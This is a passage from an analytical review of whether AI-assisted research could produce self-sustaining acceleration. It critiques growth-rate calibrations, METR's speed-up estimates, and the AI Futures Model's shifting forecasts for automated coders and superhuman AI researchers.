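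The measures aren't comparable enough to conclude that AI has sped up one company and not the other. Each company uses its own index and selection of benchmarks. A slope ratio has no units, so a point can be larger on one index than on the other, but the comparison requires a point near the top of each scale to represent as much progress as one near the bottom. On Anthropic's index alone, the slope ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about task difficulty, and an analyst who got 1.1 might also have reported no significant speed-up.

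The automation figures also measure different things. Google DeepMind counted code changes that needed human involvement, while Anthropic estimates how much of its research and development work Claude leads. Google DeepMind also assessed itself, whereas METR, an outside organisation, assessed Anthropic, though it depended on the company for access.

The two companies' public models can at least be compared on a common scale, the public ECI. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and just behind the two leading models. They describe this as the closest Gemini had been to the frontier since February. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic progressing at twice its old speed while Google DeepMind's speed stayed the same. But a single release is weak evidence of a trend, and the public index doesn't include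 Anthropic's unreleased models.

By late November, Google DeepMind's message had changed. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The article uses the phrase broadly, to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

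This doesn't necessarily contradict the October report. AI could be supplying much of the growth in research input that steady progress requires, without making progress any faster. Things may also have changed in the intervening weeks. Kavukcuoglu's remark doesn't help decide between these possibilities, because it included no growth rate, and releases can become more frequent without progress getting faster.

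### Would a faster rate sustain itself?

Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, the loop condition may not hold, because a rate of progress can rise once and fall back. For example, *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of METR's data, suggests that the 80 per cent time horizon rose rapidly while developers were scaling up reinforcement learning, then returned to its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3 model.

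The rate of software progress can also double and stay doubled without self-sustaining acceleration. Let p be the product in the loop condition, r × ε(R,C) × ε(C,A), and suppose that outside inputs such as staff and chips keep growing at a constant rate. If p is below one, software progress settles at 1/(1 − p) times the rate it would have without AI's help, or twice that rate if p is 0.5. Progress would stay at the faster rate only as long as the company kept adding people and chips.

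The table shows the growth rate of software efficiency, relative to its rate before AI helped. Every row starts with that rate doubling. The parameters are invented, with λ = β = 0.5 and efficiency tripling each year before the change.

| Case | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time boost to research, outside inputs growing as before | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
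| p = 0.5, outside inputs growing as before | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| p = 0.5, outside inputs fixed | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| p = 1.2, outside inputs fixed | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Measuring today's rate can't distinguish between these cases. A second year at twice the old rate would count against a one-time boost but would still be compatible with p well below one.

Stronger evidence would be a growth rate that kept rising by more than changes in staff or compute could explain. The clearest case would be a laboratory whose progress kept accelerating after its headcount and stock of chips had stopped growing. No leading laboratory is in that position, so for now an analyst would have to measure the growth in staff and compute and subtract its effect on progress. An analyst who missed an increase in experiment compute could mistake its effect for feedback from AI.

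METR's data cover only about a year after the break. The interval for the average growth rate over that year is 1.5 to 2.8, so the data provide very little evidence about whether the rate was still rising at the end of the year.

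## Calibrating the whole feedback loop from growth rates

Another way to find out whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration is to estimate every factor in the loop condition and multiply them. Three papers from 2026 do this with published growth rates and reach different answers. One finds that the loop is a little over half as strong as it needs to be. Another puts it almost exactly at the threshold, and the third finds that automating a modest share of the economy's tasks would be enough for explosive growth.

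### How much one more point has to add

Cunningham and colleagues have figures for two of the three factors. In their calibration, algorithmic efficiency and research input both triple every year, so the return to research is ln 3/ln 3, or 1. One per cent better algorithms raise capability by about 6.5 per cent, with capability defined as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The condition becomes

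1 × ε(R,C) × 6.5 > 1

which holds if ε(R,C) is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. One more point on the index therefore has to add about 15 per cent to research input. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from the older model to the newer one made its research 15 per cent more productive.

Nobody has measured how much AI raises research input per point. A fourfold uplift spread over 16 points gives a rough value of 9 per cent a point, or 0.087 in logarithms. That makes the whole product 0.56, below the threshold of 1. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, AI would have had to multiply research input nearly twelvefold.

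The fourfold figure is probably too high, and a lower one would strengthen the conclusion. But Cunningham and colleagues expect the true value to be rising, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the entire fourfold gain had come in the last nine of the 16 points, the recent value would already be at the threshold.

The result is also sensitive to the growth rates. The first row of the table is the published calibration, and the other rows use the same formula with different growth rates.

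| Efficiency growth per year | Research input growth per year | Return to research | Threshold per ECI point | Product at the rough value of 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3× | 1.00 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 10× | 3× | 2.10 | 7% | 1.18 |
| 3× | 5× | 0.68 | 23% | 0.38 |
| 10× | 5× | 1.43 | 11% | 0.81 |

Both changes are plausible. Ho's 2026 estimate of software progress across all stages of training is tenfold a year, and research input at OpenAI may recently have grown about fivefold a year if we count the surge in coding agents. If we assume only the faster software progress, the same 9 per cent is enough for a self-sustaining acceleration.

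Together, the borrowed figures imply how fast the index should rise, so an analyst can't change one without adjusting the others. If efficiency triples and training compute grows 4.5-fold each year, the index should gain 6.5 × (ln 3 + ln 4.5), or about 17 points a year. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the middle of 2026, or roughly 12 a year. If efficiency instead grows tenfold a year, the predicted gain is 25 points a year, about twice the actual rate.

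At least one of the figures must be wrong for Anthropic, quite possibly the 6.5. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so a regression of the index on compute gives too steep a slope unless it controls for release dates. Lowering the slope until the prediction matches 12 points a year gives 4.6 with threefold software progress and 3.2 with tenfold progress. The thresholds are then 22 and 15 per cent, both above the rough value of 9. Cunningham and colleagues don't make this correction. It depends on a guess about Anthropic's training compute, but it removes much of the apparent benefit of faster software progress.

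### Narrow and broad capability

The calibration treats capability as a single number, though the feedback loop depends only on the abilities that help improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities, C₁, and distinguish them from broad capabilities, C₂, which affect economic output but do not appear in the loop condition.

Broad capabilities grow at the rate ε(C₂,A) × g(A). For them to accelerate too, the first factor must not fall faster than the second rises, which adds a term to the condition:

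(1 − β) + λ × ε(R,C₁) × ε(C₁,A) + d ln ε(C₂,A)/d ln A > 1

The new term, a "superelasticity", is the percentage change in ε(C₂,A) when algorithmic efficiency rises by one per cent. Suppose the first two terms add up to 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency then raises its growth rate by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 15 per cent. If the same doubling cuts ε(C₂,A) by 19 per cent (a superelasticity of −0.3), broad capabilities grow about 7 per cent more slowly than before the doubling.

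Something like this could happen if optimising code needs little beyond more training, while other kinds of work also need data that nobody has collected. Computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems. But other work that is easy to check, such as much of mathematics and programming, would probably accelerate too. A narrow system might also discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

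Two of the paper's co-authors write in a note for METR (2026) that they care about recursive self-improvement because they want to forecast capabilities. The single number is a weakness for that purpose, because a narrow acceleration could satisfy the calibrated condition without producing the broad gains it seems to imply.

### Splitting research into tasks

Combining all research into one quantity also implies that enough copies of a weak model can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that, by the same logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His alternative divides research into many tasks, as Aghion and colleagues do.

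AI can do a share α of these tasks, and people must do the rest. The number of researchers, L, and the chips that run AI workers are both fixed. X is the amount of labour those AI workers supply, measured in researcher-equivalents, and it rises as AI does each task more cheaply. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below one. If the laboratory allocates people and chips as well as it can, research input is

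R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The formula applies while α is below X/(L + X). Above that, AI labour is spread over so many tasks that people return to some of the automated ones, and R equals L + X. The table shows R for a laboratory with 100 researchers, using Tadepalli's baseline σ of 0.61.

| AI labour, in researcher-equivalents | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% of tasks |
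|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 430 | 1,100 |
| 100,000 | 580 | 20,600 |

When AI can do only half the tasks, a hundredfold increase in AI labour raises research input by about a third, because the other half still depends on 100 people. Even unlimited AI labour would raise it only to about 590. Economists call this a Baumol effect. Raising the automated share to 90 per cent without adding AI labour also has a limited effect, because the same AI workers have to cover more tasks. Together, the two changes multiply research input nearly 50-fold.

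An explosion therefore requires both to keep improving. Tadepalli uses A for the general level of AI technology, which is wider than the training efficiency it stood for above. Efficiency on automated tasks rises in proportion to A^η, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ). There are then two returns, one for efficiency and one for capability:

r_E = λη/β  and  r_C = λμ/[(1−σ)β]

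Both returns must exceed one for growth to accelerate in the long run. Each one per cent rise in A eventually changes the growth rate by β × (r* − 1) per cent, where r* is the smaller of the two returns. A very high return on one side therefore can't compensate for a low return on the other.

### From time horizons to automated tasks

On a balanced growth path, r_E equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input, much like the return to research in earlier estimates. Calculating the capability return also requires the rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks, and there is no public record of that rate. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but it publishes only totals.

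Tadepalli infers the rate from time horizons. He assumes a model can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none of the longer ones. The automated share then depends on how researchers divide their hours between short and long tasks. For tasks above four hours, he assumes a Pareto tail, in which the share of hours spent on tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k).

Under this assumption, each doubling of the time horizon automates the same fraction of whatever work is left. Tadepalli estimates k at 1.31, which makes the fraction 1 − 2^(−1.31), or about 60 per cent. If people still had to do half of the work, two doublings would reduce that to 8 per cent. The human-only share shrinks at k times the growth rate of the horizon, g(h). Only the part of that growth that comes from software, s, would continue on a fixed stock of chips, so

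r_C = k × s × g(h) / [(1−σ) × g(R)]

This is an ingenious way around the missing data, but the estimate of k depends on only a few long tasks. Tadepalli estimates k from the 96 METR tasks with measured human times, only 15 of which took people more than four hours. If the tail starts at two hours instead of four, k falls to 0.73, and at one hour it falls to 0.52. A true Pareto tail would give about the same k at every starting point. k's increase with later starting points may mean that the tail has a different shape, or that the lack of very long tasks makes the tail look steeper than it is. METR also designed or chose most of these tasks to test AI models, so their lengths may differ from those of tasks in a real laboratory.

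### The six inputs and the two returns

Tadepalli's calibration needs six inputs. The growth rates in the table are in log points per year. The last column shows what share of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs would disappear if that input were known exactly.

| Input | Baseline | Range | Share of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency on a fixed task | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | 45% |
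| Growth of research labour | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | 11% |
| Growth of the time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | under 1% |
| Software's share of that growth | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | 1% |
| Tail index, k | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | 2% |
| Substitution between tasks, σ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | 2% |

The baseline efficiency return is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. The capability return is 1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93 / (0.39 × 0.86), which comes to 3.45 with unrounded inputs. Both exceed one, so the baseline predicts an explosion, but a 6 per cent fall in the efficiency return would be almost enough to prevent it.

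The efficiency figure of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates that measure different things. Dividing each estimate by 0.86 shows how much the result depends on which one is used.

| Source of the efficiency estimate | Weight | Growth per year | Efficiency return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference prices at a fixed test score | 1/2 | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Pretraining compute for language models | 1/6 | 0.99 | 1.15 |
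| Training compute for computer vision | 1/6 | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Retraining experiments, gains that don't depend on scale | 1/6 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

With the lowest estimate, research input would have to double about ten times for efficiency to double once. An explosion would be impossible in this model, however quickly AI learned to do new tasks. Tadepalli takes this estimate from the work of Gundlach and colleagues, after removing the gains that appeared only as training runs grew. Removing them is defensible in a forecast with fixed compute, but the estimate concerns training instead of inference and is probably too low for this purpose.

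### What the 49 per cent means

To see how the uncertainties combine, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs at random from these ranges. The efficiency return exceeded one in 56 per cent of the draws and the capability return in 85 per cent. Both exceeded one in 49 per cent, and these were the draws with an explosion. Only the capability return exceeded one in another 37 per cent, only the efficiency return in 7 per cent, and neither in the remaining 7 per cent.

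Tadepalli says explicitly that the 49 per cent figure is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. He chose the ranges to span the published evidence, not to express how likely each value is, and different ranges would give a different share. For instance, the simulation spreads the efficiency rate around the average of 0.92. One of its four sources gives 0.09, which is nearly six standard deviations below that average, so in practice the simulation never draws a value that low.

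We can correct this roughly by treating the four estimates as rival possibilities, each with its own margin of error. The share of draws with an efficiency return above one is then about 57 per cent, hardly different from before. But if we give the lowest estimate half the weight instead of a sixth, the share drops to about a third. The final percentage depends heavily on these weights, and no statistical rule determines which are right.

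All 200,000 draws also share the model's assumptions. The model leaves out experiments, so no draw can show whether a shortage of experiment compute would stop an explosion. The conditions for an explosion also describe long-run behavior, so a draw that meets them might accelerate too slowly for anyone to notice for years.

Tadepalli puts more trust in the finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, because the efficiency return was lower than the capability return in 80 per cent of draws. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Better measurements of the cost of running models at a fixed level of performance would therefore be especially valuable, at least if the capability return is as high as he estimates.

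### Several sectors and the wider economy

Tadepalli holds the stock of chips fixed, as do Cunningham and colleagues in their calibration. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) lets the stock vary. Its model has several research sectors, and progress in one makes research in the others more productive. The model also has an economic loop, in which higher output funds more research and computing power.

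When several sectors grow at once, whether growth accelerates depends on a matrix of elasticities, M, rather than a single product of them. Each entry is the percentage change in one sector's rate of discovery when another sector's technology improves by one per cent. As Cunningham and colleagues explain, growth is self-sustaining if the largest eigenvalue of M is above one. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a particular combination of inputs. If all the sectors' technologies improve in the right proportions, the percentage rise in each sector's rate of discovery equals the percentage improvement in its technology multiplied by the largest eigenvalue.

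A small example with invented numbers has two sectors, software and chip design.

| | Software improves by 1% | Chips improve by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of software discovery | +0.8% | +0.3% |
| Rate of chip discovery | +0.3% | +0.7% |

On its own, neither sector could sustain an acceleration, because 0.8 and 0.7 are both below one. For two sectors, the largest eigenvalue is

[(0.8 + 0.7) + √((0.8 − 0.7)² + 4 × 0.3 × 0.3)] / 2 = 1.05

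so together they can. There is a shortcut when each sector falls short alone. Multiply the two shortfalls, 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and compare the result with the product of the two cross-effects, 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Growth accelerates if the second number is larger. With cross-effects of 0.2 instead of 0.3, their product is only 0.04, the eigenvalue is 0.96, and growth slows. An analyst who studied software alone would find 0.8 in both cases and miss the difference.

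In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary of their paper for a wider audience, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report that automating just 13 per cent of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, and automating 8 per cent would double long-run growth. Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much towards explosive growth as automating one in ordinary production, because chip research has historically had much weaker diminishing returns. In an illustrative simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of tasks elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years.

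These results depend on a Cobb-Douglas function for combining tasks, which understates bottlenecks if tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks are important, but they show that explosive growth is still possible if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough, a condition close to Tadepalli's condition on capability. They also warn that an economy only just above the threshold might take many decades to reach explosive growth.

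The economic loop may matter for a single company well before it matters for a whole economy. Revenue at AI companies has roughly tripled each year. If the index rises 12 points a year and capability causes all of the revenue growth, each point adds about 9 per cent to revenue, which equals the rough estimate of how much a point adds to research input. If the return to research is one, the loop from revenue through training compute back to capability would be about as strong as the software loop. This estimate is generous because revenue also grows as customers get used to the products, and buying chips takes time. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their calibration, partly because they expect them to be slower and partly because including them would require five more elasticities.

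### How long each round takes

All three models assume that improvements feed back into research immediately, but a laboratory has to train and deploy a new AI model before it can help build the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the time for one round of this loop the generation time. It argues that growth can't reach infinity in finite time unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero, and that recent economics-style models make such growth look easier than it is.

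For example, suppose each generation takes three months, and successive generations multiply efficiency by 2, 4, 8 and so on. After a year, efficiency is about a thousand times higher, and after two years it is about 69 billion times higher. Efficiency grows far faster than exponentially, but it is still finite at every date.

Epoch AI similarly argues that limits on doing research in parallel could delay a singularity. An eigenvalue or return above one does not measure how much a very large number of AI researchers could shorten each round, so a forecast based on it may get the direction of change right but the date badly wrong.

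### Missing inputs and standards of fit

Experiment compute is the most serious omission. Cunningham and colleagues include it in research input, but they calculate their threshold from growth rates in years when experiment compute was growing quickly, and ε(R,C) would probably be lower with a fixed stock of chips. Tadepalli's model leaves it out, although the top of his range for research input comes from an estimate that includes it. Using that estimate, 1.15 log points a year, lowers the efficiency return to 0.80 and the capability return to about 2.6. In the Cobb-Douglas version of the model by Davidson and colleagues, shortages slow growth but never set a ceiling.

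Training data gets even less attention. Cunningham and colleagues discuss it as a possible bottleneck but leave it out of their calibration, and Tadepalli's model doesn't include it. Davidson and colleagues' threshold depends only on labour's share of income, the strength of diminishing returns in each technology sector, and the share of tasks that AI has automated.

The models also differ on full automation. Tadepalli's human-only share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so his model can't describe a laboratory where AI does everything. The model also counts better-than-human work on a task as greater efficiency, so it can't easily represent an AI with exceptional judgement about what to research. Davidson and colleagues assume full automation of software research in their six-year simulation. Cunningham and colleagues' condition would still apply under full automation, but their rough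 value for ε(R,C) comes from a period when people directed the research.

All three are calibrations rather than joint estimates. Tadepalli comes slightly closer to joint estimation, because the growth of the time horizon and the tail index both come from METR's tasks. But the simulation keeps even the draws that would reproduce the past badly, which joint estimation would reject. Davidson and colleagues take their returns to research from studies by Bloom and colleagues and by Ho and colleagues. None of the three has a published test against later observations.

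Figures from Anthropic allow a crude test of Tadepalli's capability return. With a k of 1.31 and horizon growth of 1.93, the human-only share of research should fall to about a twelfth of its size each year, or by roughly 70 per cent in six months. But the share of Anthropic's research and development work that Claude did not lead fell by only about a quarter between February and August 2026. Using that slower rate in the formula gives a capability return of about 0.8 instead of 3.45.

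The comparison is biased against the model in some ways, because Claude may be able to do tasks that people still lead, companies take time to hand over work, and the shift could speed up after a slow start. Even so, the gap is wide enough to cast doubt on the finding that efficiency is the main obstacle, because that finding depends on the capability return being well above one.

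## Simulation models that forecast from trends and judgement

A growth-rate calibration can indicate whether progress should speed up or slow down, but it doesn't give dates, so forecasters build simulators to estimate them. A simulator starts from today's computing power, staff and software, calculates how much research they produce over a short period, adds the resulting improvement to the software, and repeats. It needs many values that a calibration can leave out, such as how many chips companies will buy in 2029, or how capable a model must be to take over a given share of the work. Forecasters have data for some of these values and guess the rest.

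### One step of a simulation

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a small simulator with eight parameters. In the notation used so far, its equation for algorithmic efficiency is

dA/dt = [L/(1−f)]^α × C^ζ × A^(1−β)

L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so each of those tasks gets more people as f rises. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute matter. The share f follows an S-shaped curve in effective compute, which is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

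Suppose AI can do 40 per cent of the tasks, and in one year efficiency grows fivefold, compute 2.6-fold and staff twofold. The table uses values within METR's ranges: α = 0.2, ζ = 0.7, β = 0.6, and a 20-fold rise in effective compute needed to raise automation from 50 to 73 per cent.

| Change over the year | Effect on the growth rate of efficiency |
|---|---|
| Automation rises from 40% to 61% and staff double, so people per remaining task rise 3.1-fold | × 1.25 |
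| Compute rises 2.6-fold | × 1.95 |
| Efficiency rises fivefold, so ideas are harder to find | × 0.38 |
| All three together | × 0.93 |

Efficiency therefore grows about 4.5-fold in the second year, slightly less than in the first, even though AI has automated a fifth of all the tasks in the meantime. A computer does the same calculation in much smaller steps and repeats the whole run with many different parameter values.

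In METR's median run, AI can do 99 per cent of AI research in 2032. METR describes the parameter values as educated guesses and puts little weight on the exact date. METR wanted to test the model on data from before 2026, but thinks this is probably not feasible because AI did so little of the research before 2025.

### The AI Futures Model

METR's simulator is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, released the full model in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides the future into three stages. The first ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that can do all of a company's coding. The second ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes human researchers obsolete. In the third, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence or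 until progress gradually stops for lack of compute.

In the first stage, AI takes over more coding tasks as effective compute rises. Coding labour and experiment compute then combine in a constant-elasticity function. The elasticity of substitution is about 0.87 at the median setting, which is within the range that Forethought favours.

The second stage depends on research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. The model multiplies the output of experiments by taste, and assumes that the best researchers get 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher does. If taste doubles m times whenever efficiency doubles, while coding labour and compute stay fixed, then

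dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β+m)

and progress accelerates if m is greater than β. This is the loop condition again, with taste as the only channel for feedback. The AI Futures Project calls this case a "taste-only singularity". It happens in 38 per cent of simulations with the parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the modellers. In the median case, each doubling of AI's contribution takes 20 per cent longer than the one before.

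The modellers say openly that only some of the values come from data. The table shows where several of the important ones come from.

| Parameter | Basis |
|---|---|
| Current doubling time of the time horizon | METR's measurements, with some judgement about which period to use |
| Whether each further doubling gets easier | Judgement |
| Time horizon an Automated Coder needs | Judgement |
| Growth of compute and staff | Projection by the modellers |
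| Speed at which AI's research taste improves | How fast AI passed through the human range on other measures |
| AI's research taste when coding is fully automated | Judgement |
| Research speed with unlimited coding labour | Judgement, with a 90% range from 2 to 201 times |

Some of the guesses strongly affect the forecast dates. According to METR, changing the second parameter in the table alone could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the modellers, found that dropping the assumption that doublings get easier delayed his own forecast date by five years, to 2034.

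The modellers also adjust the output by hand. Lifland added about a year and a half to his median for the Automated Coder, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes and for shortages of training data, which the model leaves out.

### Revisions from December to August

With Lifland's median values, the model behind *AI 2027* predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the December model predicted one in December 2031. The forecast changed more because of corrections to the old model than because of new evidence about AI. About two of the five years came from reducing the effect of early automation. The old model had in effect set β to zero, an unnoticed assumption that ideas never get harder to find, and its code also had a bug that exaggerated early automation. Another year came from including experiment compute, which the old model left out.

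In 2026 the forecasts moved the other way. The table gives each forecaster's median date for an Automated Coder after adjustments.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April shift. Newer models had continued the fast recent trend in time horizons, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The new doubling times follow from measurements, but the lower requirement reflects a change in Kokotajlo's judgement about what the measurements mean, and no dataset can determine how large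 that change should have been.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wanted something better than the time horizon. They wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they didn't know which time horizon, if any finite one, would correspond to an Automated Coder. They added two other ways to set the capability level an Automated Coder needs. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which had so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift.

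### The uplift extrapolation

The simple version of the uplift method has three parameters. Kokotajlo's median values are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 when coding is fully automated. Subtracting one leaves only the gain from AI, which is zero when AI makes no difference.

The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or 4.25, doublings. At five months each, they take about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. Each of the other rows in the table changes one value.

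| Uplift now | Doubling time of the gain | Uplift needed | Months | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 10 months | 20 | 42 | March 2030 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The uplift required has little effect on the forecast date, which is an advantage over forecasting from the time horizon. The last row uses the full model's median of 32, and its date is only four months later. The doubling time matters most, and the evidence for it is poor. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain (uplift minus one) therefore rose twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the later survey concerned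 Mythos Preview, a model well above the trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who felt the true figure was longer.

They argue that exaggeration by staff affects the doubling time only if it has been getting worse. That holds if people exaggerate the gain by a constant factor. But the first survey found a gain of only 0.25, so a small error there makes a large difference. If the true uplift at the start had been 1.5 instead of 1.25, the gain would have risen sixfold instead of twelvefold. The two surveys also used different samples and averages. The first figure is a median among heavy users of Claude Code, and the second is a geometric mean from another sample.

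A reader raised a different objection in the comments on the post, that making programmers much faster is not the same as being able to do without them. The full model addresses this by assuming that uplift rises because AI takes over more of the tasks, and that eventually no task needs a person. But the uplift figures alone don't show whether the last few tasks will be as easy to automate as the earlier ones.

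All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which the forecasters found surprising and somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had set the parameters for each method. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland had looked at the simple model's results before choosing his uplift parameters.

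### Measuring research taste

Taste was the part of the model with the least direct evidence. In October, *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured it by giving 20 AI models eight open-ended research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, and the same separate coding agent ran the experiments for every model. Sherburn compared the models with 24 human experts by how much experiment compute they needed to reach the same score. A model that needs half as much compute as the best expert has twice the taste. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had 2.3 times the best expert's taste, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

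TasteVal's figure of 2.3 can't be used directly in the AI Futures Model because it multiplies experiment compute, whereas taste in the model multiplies research output. The model assumes diminishing returns to compute, with an exponent of 0.65, so 2.3 times as much compute would raise research output at most 1.7-fold (2.3^0.65).

How fast taste improves is even less clear. By the compute measure, the best models' taste has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the final scores in the same experiments show a doubling time of 14.6 months, with no break in the trend. The rates probably differ because experts improve slowly late in a project, so a slightly better score counts as a large saving in compute. An analyst could use either rate, and the resulting forecasts would be very different.

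### The move to 2027

The largest revision came in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold AI-driven speed-up. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given such a speed-up less than a 4 per cent chance. Everyone who wrote the update now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

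Several simple extrapolations, of research taste, staff-reported uplift and the share of Anthropic's research that AI had automated, gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Filtering the existing model to keep only the simulations that reproduced a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 gave a median date of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May pushes the date back, because the remaining runs are ones in which the speed-up grew more slowly than in most of those that pass the first filter.

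Filtering comes closer to fitting the model than anything else its authors have done, because it rejects parameter values that contradict an observation. But it treats the observation as certain. Suppose a study like METR's would report a speed-up this large 80 per cent of the time if it were real, and 10 per cent of the time if it weren't. Starting from the model's 4 per cent, the probability that the speed-up is real rises to (0.04 × 0.8)/(0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1), or 25 per cent. Filtering treats it as 100 per cent. These error rates are invented, and the model's 4 per cent may have been far too low, but a forecast from the filtered runs alone would still be overconfident.

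The runs that pass the filter are also the unusual ones, and they come from a model that had just failed badly. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure in the model's parameters and structure but reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they warned of possible errors.

### Is it reasonable to move this far?

The forecasters have good reasons to revise often. In December they presented the model as a way to make their reasoning explicit and to take in new evidence as it arrived. Kokotajlo said in advance that he would shorten his forecast if time horizons kept growing fast or if AI revenue grew at least fourfold in 2026, and lengthen it if revenue only doubled. Time horizons did keep growing fast. The group has also revised its forecasts in both directions, including a five-year delay in December. When something happens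 that a forecaster gave a 4 per cent chance, revising the forecast is better than leaving it unchanged.

But large revisions also show that the earlier evidence was compatible with a very wide range of dates, since a few more months of evidence could move the forecast by a year or more. The published intervals are wide too. In August, Lifland's 80 per cent range for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070. A forecast that wide is honest, but almost no outcome in the next few years could count against it.

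The direction of the revisions is also a concern. A well-calibrated forecaster shouldn't be able to predict which way the next revision will go, but in December Kokotajlo expected to shorten his forecast once he had looked further into private information he already had. In principle he could have shortened it straight away. All three updates in 2026 then moved towards earlier dates.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the change was in the right direction but overdue, since AI companies had been describing faster progress for months. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below half, and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence that year as the default.

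Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, raises the stronger objection that METR's report has no bearing on the later step from a superhuman researcher to an AI that beats experts at everything, because METR studied how AI affects AI research. People who expect slow progress mostly doubt that step, because other fields lack the data that AI research has. The AI Futures Model treats the step as one more milestone on the same path.

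Tadepalli also doubts the uplift that the estimated acceleration seems to require. In an earlier post, he explained most of the acceleration by assuming that AI made each researcher seven times as fast. If research speed rises only with the square root of headcount, that is equivalent to having 49 times as many researchers. Anthropic should then prefer losing 98 per cent of its researchers to losing its AI, which he finds absurd. OpenAI's staff would give up 40 per cent of headcount, which by the same rule implies an uplift of only about 1.3. The comparison is a little unfair because OpenAI asked about frontier models relative to the older GPT-5.2, so the answer leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 had already added.

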